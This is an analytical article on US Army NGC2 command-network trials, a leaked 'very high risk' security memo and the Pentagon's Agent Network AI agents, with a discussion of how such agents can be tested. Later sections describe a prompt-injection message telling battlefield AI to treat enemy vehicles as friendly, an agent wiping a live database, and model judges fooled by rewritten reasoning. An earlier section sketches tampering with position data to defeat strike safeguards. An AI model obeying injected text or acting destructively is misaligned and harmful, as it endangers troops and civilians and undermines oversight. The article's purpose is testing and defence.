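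An officer at the same exercise said the time to clear a strike had fallen from minutes to seconds. Clearing a strike means confirming that the airspace is empty, friendly soldiers are out of the way and a weapon is ready, which used to take up to 20 minutes. The time saved is valuable if the map is right, but a staff relying on outdated positions could hit the wrong place. Some of the old 20 minutes may have been spent on radio calls that would have caught such an error.

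The Army also cut a company of rocket launchers off from its headquarters and told it to fire with the data it had. The launchers could still share data with each other, according to the Anduril executive. This is useful because an enemy will try to jam the network. But the company and its headquarters then have separate maps, which can diverge while the link is down. When the link returns, the software has to identify which reports are newer and which describe the same vehicle. A test of this would compare both maps with the true positions before and after the units reconnect.

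The Army's operational testers wrote detailed reports after several of these events. According to GAO's summary of the early 2026 report, they found progress in all four layers and planned to examine next how well the data layer works with poor connections.

Ivy Mass added a live opponent and a "red team" that attacked the network. The Army had planned for soldiers to run the system largely without the suppliers' engineers, who had been working beside them all year. According to Bailey and Walker, the goals were to shorten the time from sensor to decision, speed up decisions, reduce soldiers' mental effort and make important systems more available.

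### Ten days in the desert

The 4th Infantry Division went to Fort Irwin in July 2026 for Project Convergence Capstone 6. Borgeson (2026) reports in *Project Convergence-Capstone 6* that the organisers allowed more free play than in earlier, strictly controlled experiments, to see whether NGC2 could withstand something like combat. The division fought an opposing force for nine days in a row.

Ellis told reporters that the feature that worked best was the shared display of where his soldiers were and where they believed the enemy to be (Axios' *Army turns "the dials up" on next-gen networking in California desert*). In DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’*, soldiers agreed about the live location tracking, and troops in the field also found some of the AI applications useful. The reporter spent four days at the exercise and spoke with dozens of soldiers, suppliers and officials.

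Soldiers also complained that hardware overheated, connections dropped fairly often, and some applications did not show all the data they needed. They cooled antennas with T-shirts soaked in iced water. Some kept whiteboard maps because they were still learning to use the tablets.

The July overheating was foreseeable because the division had held its earlier trials in Colorado between September and May, and a desert summer was a new condition for the equipment. Engineers could have found the weakness earlier and more cheaply by running the antennas in a heated test chamber.

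Lost connections are a particular problem for location tracking because other users may go on seeing a tablet's last reported position after it drops off the network. This could mislead them if the display doesn't clearly mark old positions, and the published accounts of the exercise don't mention whether it does. An application that leaves out data poses a similar risk.

### The "very high risk" memo

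On 5 September 2025, Army technology official Gabriele Chiulli signed an internal memo on the security of the Anduril prototype. Breaking Defense obtained the memo, and Reuters later saw it. BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025) carries the Reuters report.

Chiulli found that any authorised user could reach every application and all the data, regardless of their security clearance or need. The system kept no log of what users did. It also ran outside companies' applications that the Army had not assessed for security. One had 25 high-severity flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 vulnerabilities still to assess. Chiulli wrote that the Army should treat the system as "very high risk" because of the likelihood that an intruder would gain lasting, undetectable access. In *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity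 deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*, Pomerleau also quotes a complaint about "a rush to get capabilities into the system" without oversight.

Anduril replied that the memo was "an outdated snapshot" and that normal development had already dealt with the concerns. Palantir, which supplies part of the data layer, said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. The Army's chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, described the memo as part of a process for sorting and reducing security risks.

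Anduril's reply is plausible, since the prototype was only a few months old and the Army had found the faults itself. Palantir's reply covers only its own software, which could be sound while the system around it gave every user too much access. The Army has since described code scans and risk assessments for every application, but it does not appear to have published a new rating of the whole system. Army leaders also told Axios that cybersecurity had shaped the platform from the beginning, which is hard to reconcile with what Chiulli found.

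### How an intruder could corrupt the picture

Soldiers usually notice when a network goes down and can switch to a radio or a whiteboard. An intruder who quietly changes the data is more dangerous because the map still appears to work.

Suppose the artillery software rejects any target within 500 metres of friendly troops, and an enemy captures an unlocked tablet or gets in through a flaw in a supply application. With access as broad as Chiulli described, the intruder can see where every friendly unit is. If that access includes permission to change records, the intruder can also move a friendly platoon's symbol 600 metres to the east. The software would then accept a target at the platoon's real position, and an officer who checked the map would see no friendly troops there.

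An intruder could also make smaller changes that would resemble ordinary mistakes, such as putting a new time on an old report so that it looks fresh, deleting the mark that protects a hospital, or copying one enemy sighting under three unit names so that it looks well confirmed. The common data layer makes these changes harder to catch because the map, the artillery program and the planning tool all read the same record and would agree even if it was wrong.

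Without a log, investigators could not tell which records the intruder had changed, even after somebody found the intruder. Commanders would have to distrust all the records or go back to an older copy, which would be out of date.

Limiting what each user can change would contain such an attack. The software could also keep a log that users cannot edit, and each device could digitally sign its reports so that later changes are detectable. A signature does not help if the enemy controls the signing device, so crews would still need a way to check positions without the system, such as a radio call.

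Security also has to be bearable for its users. An early version of the tablet software made soldiers type long passwords repeatedly, in combat gloves, inside moving vehicles. Commanders had the suppliers replace this with a single login and further checks in the background. The change was probably necessary, but it makes the background checks more important if someone loses an unlocked tablet.

There is some evidence of improvement. An officer of the division told Axios that during recent testing, monitoring software detected odd behaviour in one application and automatically quarantined it while investigators checked whether an attacker had compromised it. The system Chiulli described could not have monitored its users this way. But one detection doesn't show how many intrusions the software misses, which testers could estimate by secretly altering records during an exercise. Even if the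 defenders caught all of 20 planted changes, the true miss rate could be as high as 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Testers should also count false alarms, since quarantining the artillery program by mistake could stop the guns.

The red team at Ivy Mass may have tried something similar, but the Army has not published its results. More is public about the Army's older command-post software. According to DOT&E's *Command Post Computing Environment/Tactical Server Infrastructure (CPCE/TSI)*, testers attacked it in fiscal 2024 and judged that it could survive when trained cyber defenders were protecting it. A unit therefore needs those defenders before it can rely on the map.

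### Soldier trials and formal tests

Repeated trials with soldiers find faults early. The division learned in December, seven months before the largest exercise, that its artillery software was not ready. A formal operational test near the end of development might have found the same fault much later. Formal testers also struggle to keep up with software that changes every few weeks. DOT&E acknowledges this problem in the military's cyber systems, where test agencies could not react fast enough and the services fielded tools without enough testing.

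The weakness of the Army's approach is that the people who want NGC2 also decide whether it has succeeded. The command that ran the July exercise also develops the Army's ideas for future warfare and helps choose which technologies take part. Officials had already named the exercise in 2025 as the likely point to start fielding NGC2, DefenseScoop reported. The Army chose Anduril to lead the common data layer in June 2026, a month before the exercise. On 29 July, the day the exercise ended, leaders declared NGC2 "ready to scale", according to *Army leaders* (U.S. Army, 2026), although observers could hardly have finished analysing the ten days of data.

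The leaders could draw on ten months of earlier trials, and they were open about the problems. Ellis called the system "functional but not optimized", and officials said they might drop weak hardware and redundant applications. But the Army has not published any standard that NGC2 had to meet in July, so outsiders cannot tell what result would have delayed it.

Formal testing can produce less favorable findings. DOT&E found the first full version of the older command-post software effective but "not operationally suitable" because of problems with reliability, training and usability. The Army approved it for fielding anyway, but commanders had a written warning about its faults. NGC2 was not on DOT&E's oversight list in September 2025.

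The trials may also make NGC2 look easier to use than it will be for other units. The 4th Infantry Division spent most of a year with it, often with engineers on hand. The Army's head of command-and-control purchasing has said that later units may not get as much time (DefenseScoop's *GAO warns information gaps could hinder Army’s battlefield network modernization plans*). I Corps, which is responsible for troops across the Pacific, is next to receive all four layers. The 25th Infantry Division tried NGC2 there in May, but it used Lockheed's prototype, before the Army settled on the common data layer, so those results are weaker evidence for the version I Corps will use.

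I Corps was due to receive its first software in October 2026, while III Armored Corps in Texas is getting only the transport and infrastructure layers for now (Lawrence, 2026, *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities*). I Corps hopes to have NGC2 throughout its units by the end of fiscal 2027, but its commander said this depends on resources (Ceder, 2026, *Timing to roll out US Army's NGC2 depends on funds, commander says*). This schedule leaves time for an independent test with a unit that did not help develop the system.

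### Did anyone score the decisions?

No published result from these trials includes a score for whether commanders made the right decisions. The four goals of Ivy Mass cover speed, effort and availability. At Fort Irwin, General Christopher LaNeve, the Army's vice chief of staff, said the Army was testing "decision speed". Another officer said the exercise let the Army evaluate how quickly data moved and how that helped commanders coordinate (Lee, 2026, *Soldiers employ NGC2 during Project Convergence Capstone 6*). The Army testers' unpublished reports may include such a score, but GAO does not mention one in its description of them.

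Speed is valuable because a late decision can be as bad as a wrong one, but it can also multiply mistakes. Suppose a staff approves six strikes an hour and 2 per cent are wrong, or about one every eight hours. If new software lets the same staff approve 30 an hour with the same error rate, they make a mistake every 100 minutes. A test that measured only speed would show this as a fivefold improvement.

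The July exercise was a good opportunity to measure errors. Both sides were real units on a closed range, so testers could have logged everyone's true position. For each simulated fire mission, they could have checked whether the target was an enemy, whether it was where the map showed it, and whether friendly troops were at a safe distance. If 10 of 200 missions had been wrong, the error rate would have been 5 per cent, give or take 3 percentage points. These checks would not have shown whether a commander should have attacked at all.

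Testers would also need a comparison with the old tools. Ellis had said in December that he would not take the older systems to Fort Irwin. This forced his soldiers to rely on NGC2, which exposed its faults, but no second group fought the same battle without NGC2. The Army could still make the comparison in I Corps, where some units will receive NGC2 before others, by giving units with and without it the same scenario and scoring their fire missions the same way.

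## AI agents in command posts and the limits of current tests

On the Army's new map, soldiers and sensors supply the reports, and officers work out which ones matter. The Pentagon is developing software to do some of that sorting. On 25 June 2026 it announced Agent Network, a set of AI agents that will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options within seconds. Such agents can choose what to search and may keep notes from one day to the next, so tests done before they enter service may be poor evidence of how they behave later.

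### What the Pentagon announced

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office leads the project with the US commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America. The project builds on the Palantir technology behind Maven and on software from Lumbra, a startup founded in 2025 by a former CIA officer and a former special forces officer. Perez, a reporter for the trade site MeriTalk, writes that the first uses will be military decision-making and "predictive targeting". Units would draw AI agents from a common network instead of building their own tools.

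The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* gives two main assurances. Agent Network will undergo "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" throughout development and fielding. It also "does not autonomously select or strike targets", and commanders remain in charge of every decision. The announcement does not name the testers or the standard the agents must meet. The second assurance is also limited, because an agent that picks three options out of hundreds largely determines which ones the commander never considers.

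The project began with the AI strategy that Hegseth issued in January (Department of War, 2026), which gave Agent Network a wide scope, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", and a six-month deadline for a first demonstration. Future funding for the department's AI projects will depend mainly on how much people use them and on their effect on missions. Usage is a risky measure because a fast tool can be popular even when it is wrong. The strategy also calls for removing "blockers" in areas including test and evaluation, which could mean quicker tests or fewer of them. The agents probably run on language models, and the Pentagon's AI test manual does not cover agents that do.

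### Early doubts and later progress

Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* collected several concerns at the time of the announcement. Vishal Sikka, a former head of the software company SAP, had argued in 2025 that a language model does a limited amount of calculation for each token, so it will make things up when a task needs more calculation than its tokens allow. An agent can partly avoid this problem by writing more tokens or calling an ordinary program, such as a route planner, but it still has to choose the right program and inputs.

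Illia Pashkov, the founder of SINT Labs, was impressed by AI agents but worried about how people use them. He had watched agents do weeks of analysts' work in an afternoon, but he also described a company whose agent wiped a live database. He sees the danger as a confident agent "running without a leash, a logbook, or a human who owns the call".

A Pentagon intelligence security official outside the programme told Defense One that keeping track of every agent's performance was a major challenge. According to Potomac Officers Club's *Agent Network*, which cites Breaking Defense, military and civilian staff used a Google tool to build more than 100,000 semi-autonomous agents in five weeks. Reviewing each for one hour would take 50 people about a year. Most of these agents probably do harmless office work, but someone still has to identify the others. A Pentagon team is working on the problem,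 and a Pentagon AI official praised the team's efforts in April.

The Pentagon does not appear to have announced that any command is using Agent Network in operations, or to have published results from its first demonstration. But related systems are spreading. A Pentagon official said in September that Maven had more than 100,000 users, up from about 50,000 in January (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Army Cyber Command has "mapped out" an entire network-defence team of agents, according to *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026).

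Wheatley (2026) reports in *Lumbra gets $25M in backing to help intelligence community deploy reliable AI* that Lumbra's agents were working on a top-secret defence network within six months. The company's software traces each statement an agent makes to the data behind it and continues to evaluate agents after deployment. Both features would help testers, but tracing can show an officer only where a statement came from, not whether the source was right or whether the agent overlooked a better one.

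Human approval can also become a very small step. Rozouvan reports in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* that parts of Palantir's platform can be automated to the point where a person only approves the target and the software connects the sensor to the weapon. In trials, a soldier gave that approval on a phone or tablet.

### An assurance case for a movement alert

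An assurance case has three parts. The claim is what must be true for a system to be acceptable for its intended use. The evidence is what testers have observed. The argument is the reasoning for why evidence gathered in a test supports a claim about the system in service. Richard and colleagues concentrate on the argument, because a programme can have a precise claim and plenty of test results even though nobody has examined whether the results support the claim.

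Suppose a brigade wants an agent that warns its staff when enemy columns start to move. A small assurance case might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | In clear weather, the agent raises an alert for at least 90% of enemy columns within five minutes of their setting off |
| Evidence | Testers replayed 200 recorded movements, and the agent raised an alert in time for 190 of them (95%) |
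| Argument | The recordings resemble the movements the brigade will face, the agent will use the same sources as in the test, and the agent in service will be the one that testers examined |

The evidence is good. With 190 successes in 200 trials, the true success rate under those conditions is probably at least 91 per cent. A complete case would also need a claim about false alarms.

The argument fails if the agent picks its own sources. Suppose it used drone video and a ground radar in nearly all the tests. Then the radar breaks down in the field, and the agent turns to a neighbouring unit's reports, which arrive 20 minutes late. The agent is working as designed, but it can no longer warn anyone within five minutes, so the 95 per cent figure doesn't apply.

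The agent's choices can also hide its mistakes. If it never checks the camera on the northern road, the staff will see no movement there and may assume the road is empty. In one of Richard and colleagues' scenarios, an agent maintains the shared map for a group of warships. It decides which ships and aircraft to query by estimating where the map has gaps, so a gap it misses may stay unfilled.

Testers would also struggle to explain a change in the results. If they jam the brigade's radios and the success rate drops to 80 per cent, the jamming could have lowered it directly or by causing the agent to choose different sources. To tell which, they need a record of every source the agent consulted and when.

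Text that an agent retrieves can act as an instruction, a weakness known as prompt injection. An enemy that expects the brigade to intercept its messages might broadcast one telling any AI that reads it to treat vehicles on a certain road as friendly. Software that checked only the message's format would let it through.

Memory can also make an agent behave differently in service than it did in testing. Suppose the testers cleared the agent's memory before each of the 200 trials. In service, the agent sees a column leave a depot on Monday and return that evening, and it saves a note that columns from this depot are on exercise. On Thursday, a column leaves the same depot to attack, but the agent reads its note and raises no alert. The software version hasn't changed, so ordinary rules wouldn't prompt a new test.

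The note may also look like evidence from a separate source, which would lead to the double counting that fusion engineers try to prevent. In the warship scenario, an officer coming on watch inherits a map that doesn't distinguish past observations from the agent's inferences. Clearing the agent's memory every night would bring it closer to the condition in which it was tested, but would also remove the continuity between watches that makes it useful.

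Armies rely on human analysts without statistical evidence that each one is reliable, even though analysts, like agents, choose their own sources and remember earlier alerts. This is a fair reason not to demand too much of agents. But twenty copies of an agent with a shared memory can all miss the same military column, whereas twenty analysts will usually make different mistakes.

### What 240 testing practices assume

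Richard and colleagues looked for weak links of this kind in existing test methods. They screened 26 documents, mainly American, British and NATO, and extracted 240 practices for testing AI-enabled or autonomous systems. They then identified the assumptions about the tested system that these practices depend on, and found eight that agents weaken. For seven of these, they derived ten narrower claims that an assurance case might still support.

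| Group | What established tests assume | Narrower claims |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability: testers can describe the system in advance | Its behaviour falls into classes that testers can sample; they know its inputs; they know which other systems it will connect to | The agent has a limited role and context; testers can recognise a bad plan even when the final answer looks acceptable; software checks high-consequence actions against rules before they take effect |
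| Stability: the description stays true | Repeated trials are independent samples of a stable process; evidence stays valid until someone declares a change; the objective stays fixed | Testers can tell a real change from normal variation; they can find its cause and judge whether it was justified; corrections reach everything that depends on the error in time |
| Composability: the parts predict the whole | A component behaves in the full system much as it did alone | Testers have re-established confidence in the full system; they can observe exchanges between agents; they can trace failures and their spread; they can detect new behaviour that arises from the combination |
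| Supervisability: a person can control the system | The operator understands it and has the awareness, authority and time to intervene | None derived |

A scenario about assigning forces shows why the first assumption matters. An agent proposes moving a maintenance unit between support areas, and also moving the unit that screens the main attack, one hour before the attack begins. A tester who sorts outputs by type would put both under "reassign a unit", examine one, and assume the other was similar. But the second move would leave the main force unscreened when it was most vulnerable.

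In a planning scenario, one agent divides its work among three others, which handle supplies, strikes and surveillance. Each produces a sound plan, but the plans assume different positions and timings for the same forces. Testing the three agents separately would not reveal the conflict. If agents replace the conversations in which staff officers used to settle such details, the headquarters loses a check that may never have been written down.

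Combining systems can also create security problems. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker got unsafe outputs 43 per cent of the time by using two models together, although attacking either model alone worked less than 3 per cent of the time. The attacker chose the combination deliberately, so the figure does not predict how often a command system would fail, but it is a good reason to attack the whole system in a test.

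Richard and colleagues inferred the problems from descriptions of agents and test methods, without testing any agents themselves. Classified programmes may have solved some of these problems. They found the dozen experts they interviewed through personal contacts, and many of the remedies they discuss have never been tried in a command post. The study therefore supports the conclusion that published methods cannot yet justify a broad claim such as "this agent is reliable in command and control", but it does not show how often such agents fail.

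### How errors add up over twenty steps

An agent may take many steps to produce one option, such as choosing a source, reading a report, matching it to a track and calculating an arrival time. If it takes 20 dependent steps, each is right 99 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent and uncorrected, the chance that the whole chain is right is:

0.99²⁰ = 0.82, or 82 per cent

Nearly one option in five would contain at least one error. For the whole chain to be right 99 per cent of the time, each step would have to be right about 99.95 per cent of the time, or wrong about once in 2,000 steps.

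Errors are often not independent. A confusing place name might cause mistakes at several steps of one run while other runs go smoothly. If each step in a 20-step task is right 99 per cent of the time on average, the share of flawless runs can be anywhere from 80 per cent, if no run contains more than one error, to 99 per cent, if the errors at every step fall in the same 1 per cent of runs.

Accuracy may also fall as a run gets longer, because the agent has more material to keep track of. If the last ten steps are right only 98 per cent of the time, the chance of getting every step right drops to about 74 per cent. An early mistake can also do more harm than a late one, because the agent builds on it. If an agent matches a report to the wrong convoy in step three, its later figures for fuel, route and arrival time may be calculated correctly but apply to the wrong convoy.

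If a check after each step catches and fixes 80 per cent of errors, the error rate per step falls from 1 per cent to 0.2 per cent, and 96 per cent of chains come out right. The check must be able to detect errors the agent missed, but a second copy of the same model, reading the same report, may misread the place name in the same way.

Some errors don't matter. For example, an agent can misspell a village's name and still give the right coordinates. The 82 per cent figure is therefore mainly a warning against judging a long task by the accuracy of a single step. The tests of language models that wrote planning briefs scored the finished text, so they could not show at which step an agent would go wrong.

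### Limits and rules that software can enforce

The most practical of the proposed remedies is to give the agent a bounded mission. Developers of driverless cars already declare the roads, weather and speeds a car is designed for, then test samples of those conditions. The movement agent's mission could be to watch the brigade's own area in clear weather, using 12 named sources, and to raise alerts without recommending any action. The 200 trials would then cover much more of what the agent does. But the brigade, unlike a driverless car, faces an enemy who can learn the agent's limits and wait for fog, so it needs another way to watch the roads when conditions fall outside the mission.

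A separate program can enforce some of these limits while the agent runs. It checks each proposed action and blocks any that breaks a rule, such as querying an unlisted source or changing a record in the target database. Testers can examine a dozen such rules far more thoroughly than a language model, so testing the rules provides some of the strongest evidence available for an agent.

The method works only for rules that a program can evaluate, such as "use only these 12 sources." A rule like "follow the commander's intent" is not easy to enforce this way. The program also depends on correct data, and in Minab the target database contained incorrect data.

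Testers also need to examine the steps an agent took. An agent could raise a correct alert after mistaking a farmer's tractor for the lead tank, and a test that scored only the alert would count this as a success. Reading through the steps of thousands of runs is slow, so developers often use another language model to judge them. Richard and colleagues cite research in which rewriting an agent's stated reasoning, without changing its actions, raised the rate at which model judges wrongly approved its work by up to 90 per cent. These judges can help people choose which runs to read, but their approval is weak evidence for fielding a system.

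### Repeated runs

An agent can respond differently to the same inputs, so one successful trial may be luck. In the planning scenario, two headquarters could give an agent the same problem and receive different plans, even if neither made a mistake. Testers can measure this variation by running the same task many times with the same model, tools and starting memory.

The results also provide a baseline for detecting later changes. Suppose the movement agent normally succeeds 95 per cent of the time. Testers replay 50 varied recordings every week and investigate if the agent misses six or more. If its true success rate has fallen to 85 per cent, they have a 78 per cent chance of noticing in a given week. If nothing has changed, they will investigate needlessly about one week in 26.

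Without a baseline for the normal variation between runs, people can mistake chance for improvement. Richard and colleagues cite a finding that for seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents, the reported effects were smaller than this variation. Runs are easy to repeat with a language model, so testers have little reason not to do so. However, replayed recordings contain only situations that somebody has already collected.

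### Testing that continues after fielding

Monitoring an agent in service covers new situations, but the right answers are harder to find. Software can record which sources the agent uses, how many alerts it raises and how long it takes. A sudden change warrants a closer look but doesn't prove a fault, because alerts should increase when the enemy attacks. A monitor that keeps updating its baseline for normal behaviour can miss a slow decline, so testers should keep the original baseline for comparison.

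One way to find out how memory has changed the agent's behaviour is to keep a frozen copy of the approved version and give it a sample of the same live inputs. If the copy raises an alert for Thursday's column and the agent in service does not, the saved note is a likely cause. Some differences will be improvements, as when the agent in service has correctly learned that a certain convoy carries the brigade's own fuel. If the two disagree on 2 per cent of 500 daily outputs, analysts have ten cases a day to examine, which a brigade could probably manage.

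By the time someone finds a false note, other agents may have copied it into summaries, and a planner may have built an option on one of those summaries. Deleting the original leaves the copies in place unless the software recorded what depended on it. Richard and colleagues conclude that few fielded systems keep such records, which developers have to set up before the agent starts saving notes.

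Test results should also expire, with a named person responsible for renewing them. An expiry date alone is not enough for an agent, because under the Pentagon's 30-day target for adopting new models, the agent's model could be replaced several times before a six-month result expired. A better rule would invalidate the result when the agent gets a new model, source or partner agent, or when the brigade moves to different terrain.

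Commanders at war may ignore an expired test result, as they reportedly ignored the warnings about old intelligence before the Minab strike. The approval should therefore specify what the agent does once the result expires. It might continue to find documents for analysts but stop raising alerts. Losing the alerts in the middle of a battle would hurt the brigade, so it should practise working without them beforehand.

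### The part the study leaves out

Richard and colleagues do not assess whether people can supervise these agents. That would require experiments with operators, which their collection of test practices did not cover. It would also require a stable measure of the agent's performance, because nobody can judge whether an officer trusts an agent too much without knowing how reliable it is. Their study examines the Pentagon's promise of rigorous testing but mostly leaves out its promise of human control.

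Research on other automated systems has found that more automation usually improves routine performance but makes people slower to recover when it fails. In studies of people supervising vehicles and ships remotely, how much time they had was one of the best predictors of whether they took over successfully. Agent Network's main selling point is that it produces options within seconds. Harper reports that the Pentagon's AI chief told a conference that Maven had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days in Iran, an average of about one every four minutes.

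AI agents that produce options faster could give officers more time to think, if commanders let them keep the time saved. Testers could find out whether officers use that time by setting a fixed deadline for each decision and recording how long officers spend checking the agent's work. Testers should base some options on fresh observations and others on the agent's own saved notes, and ask the officers which are which.
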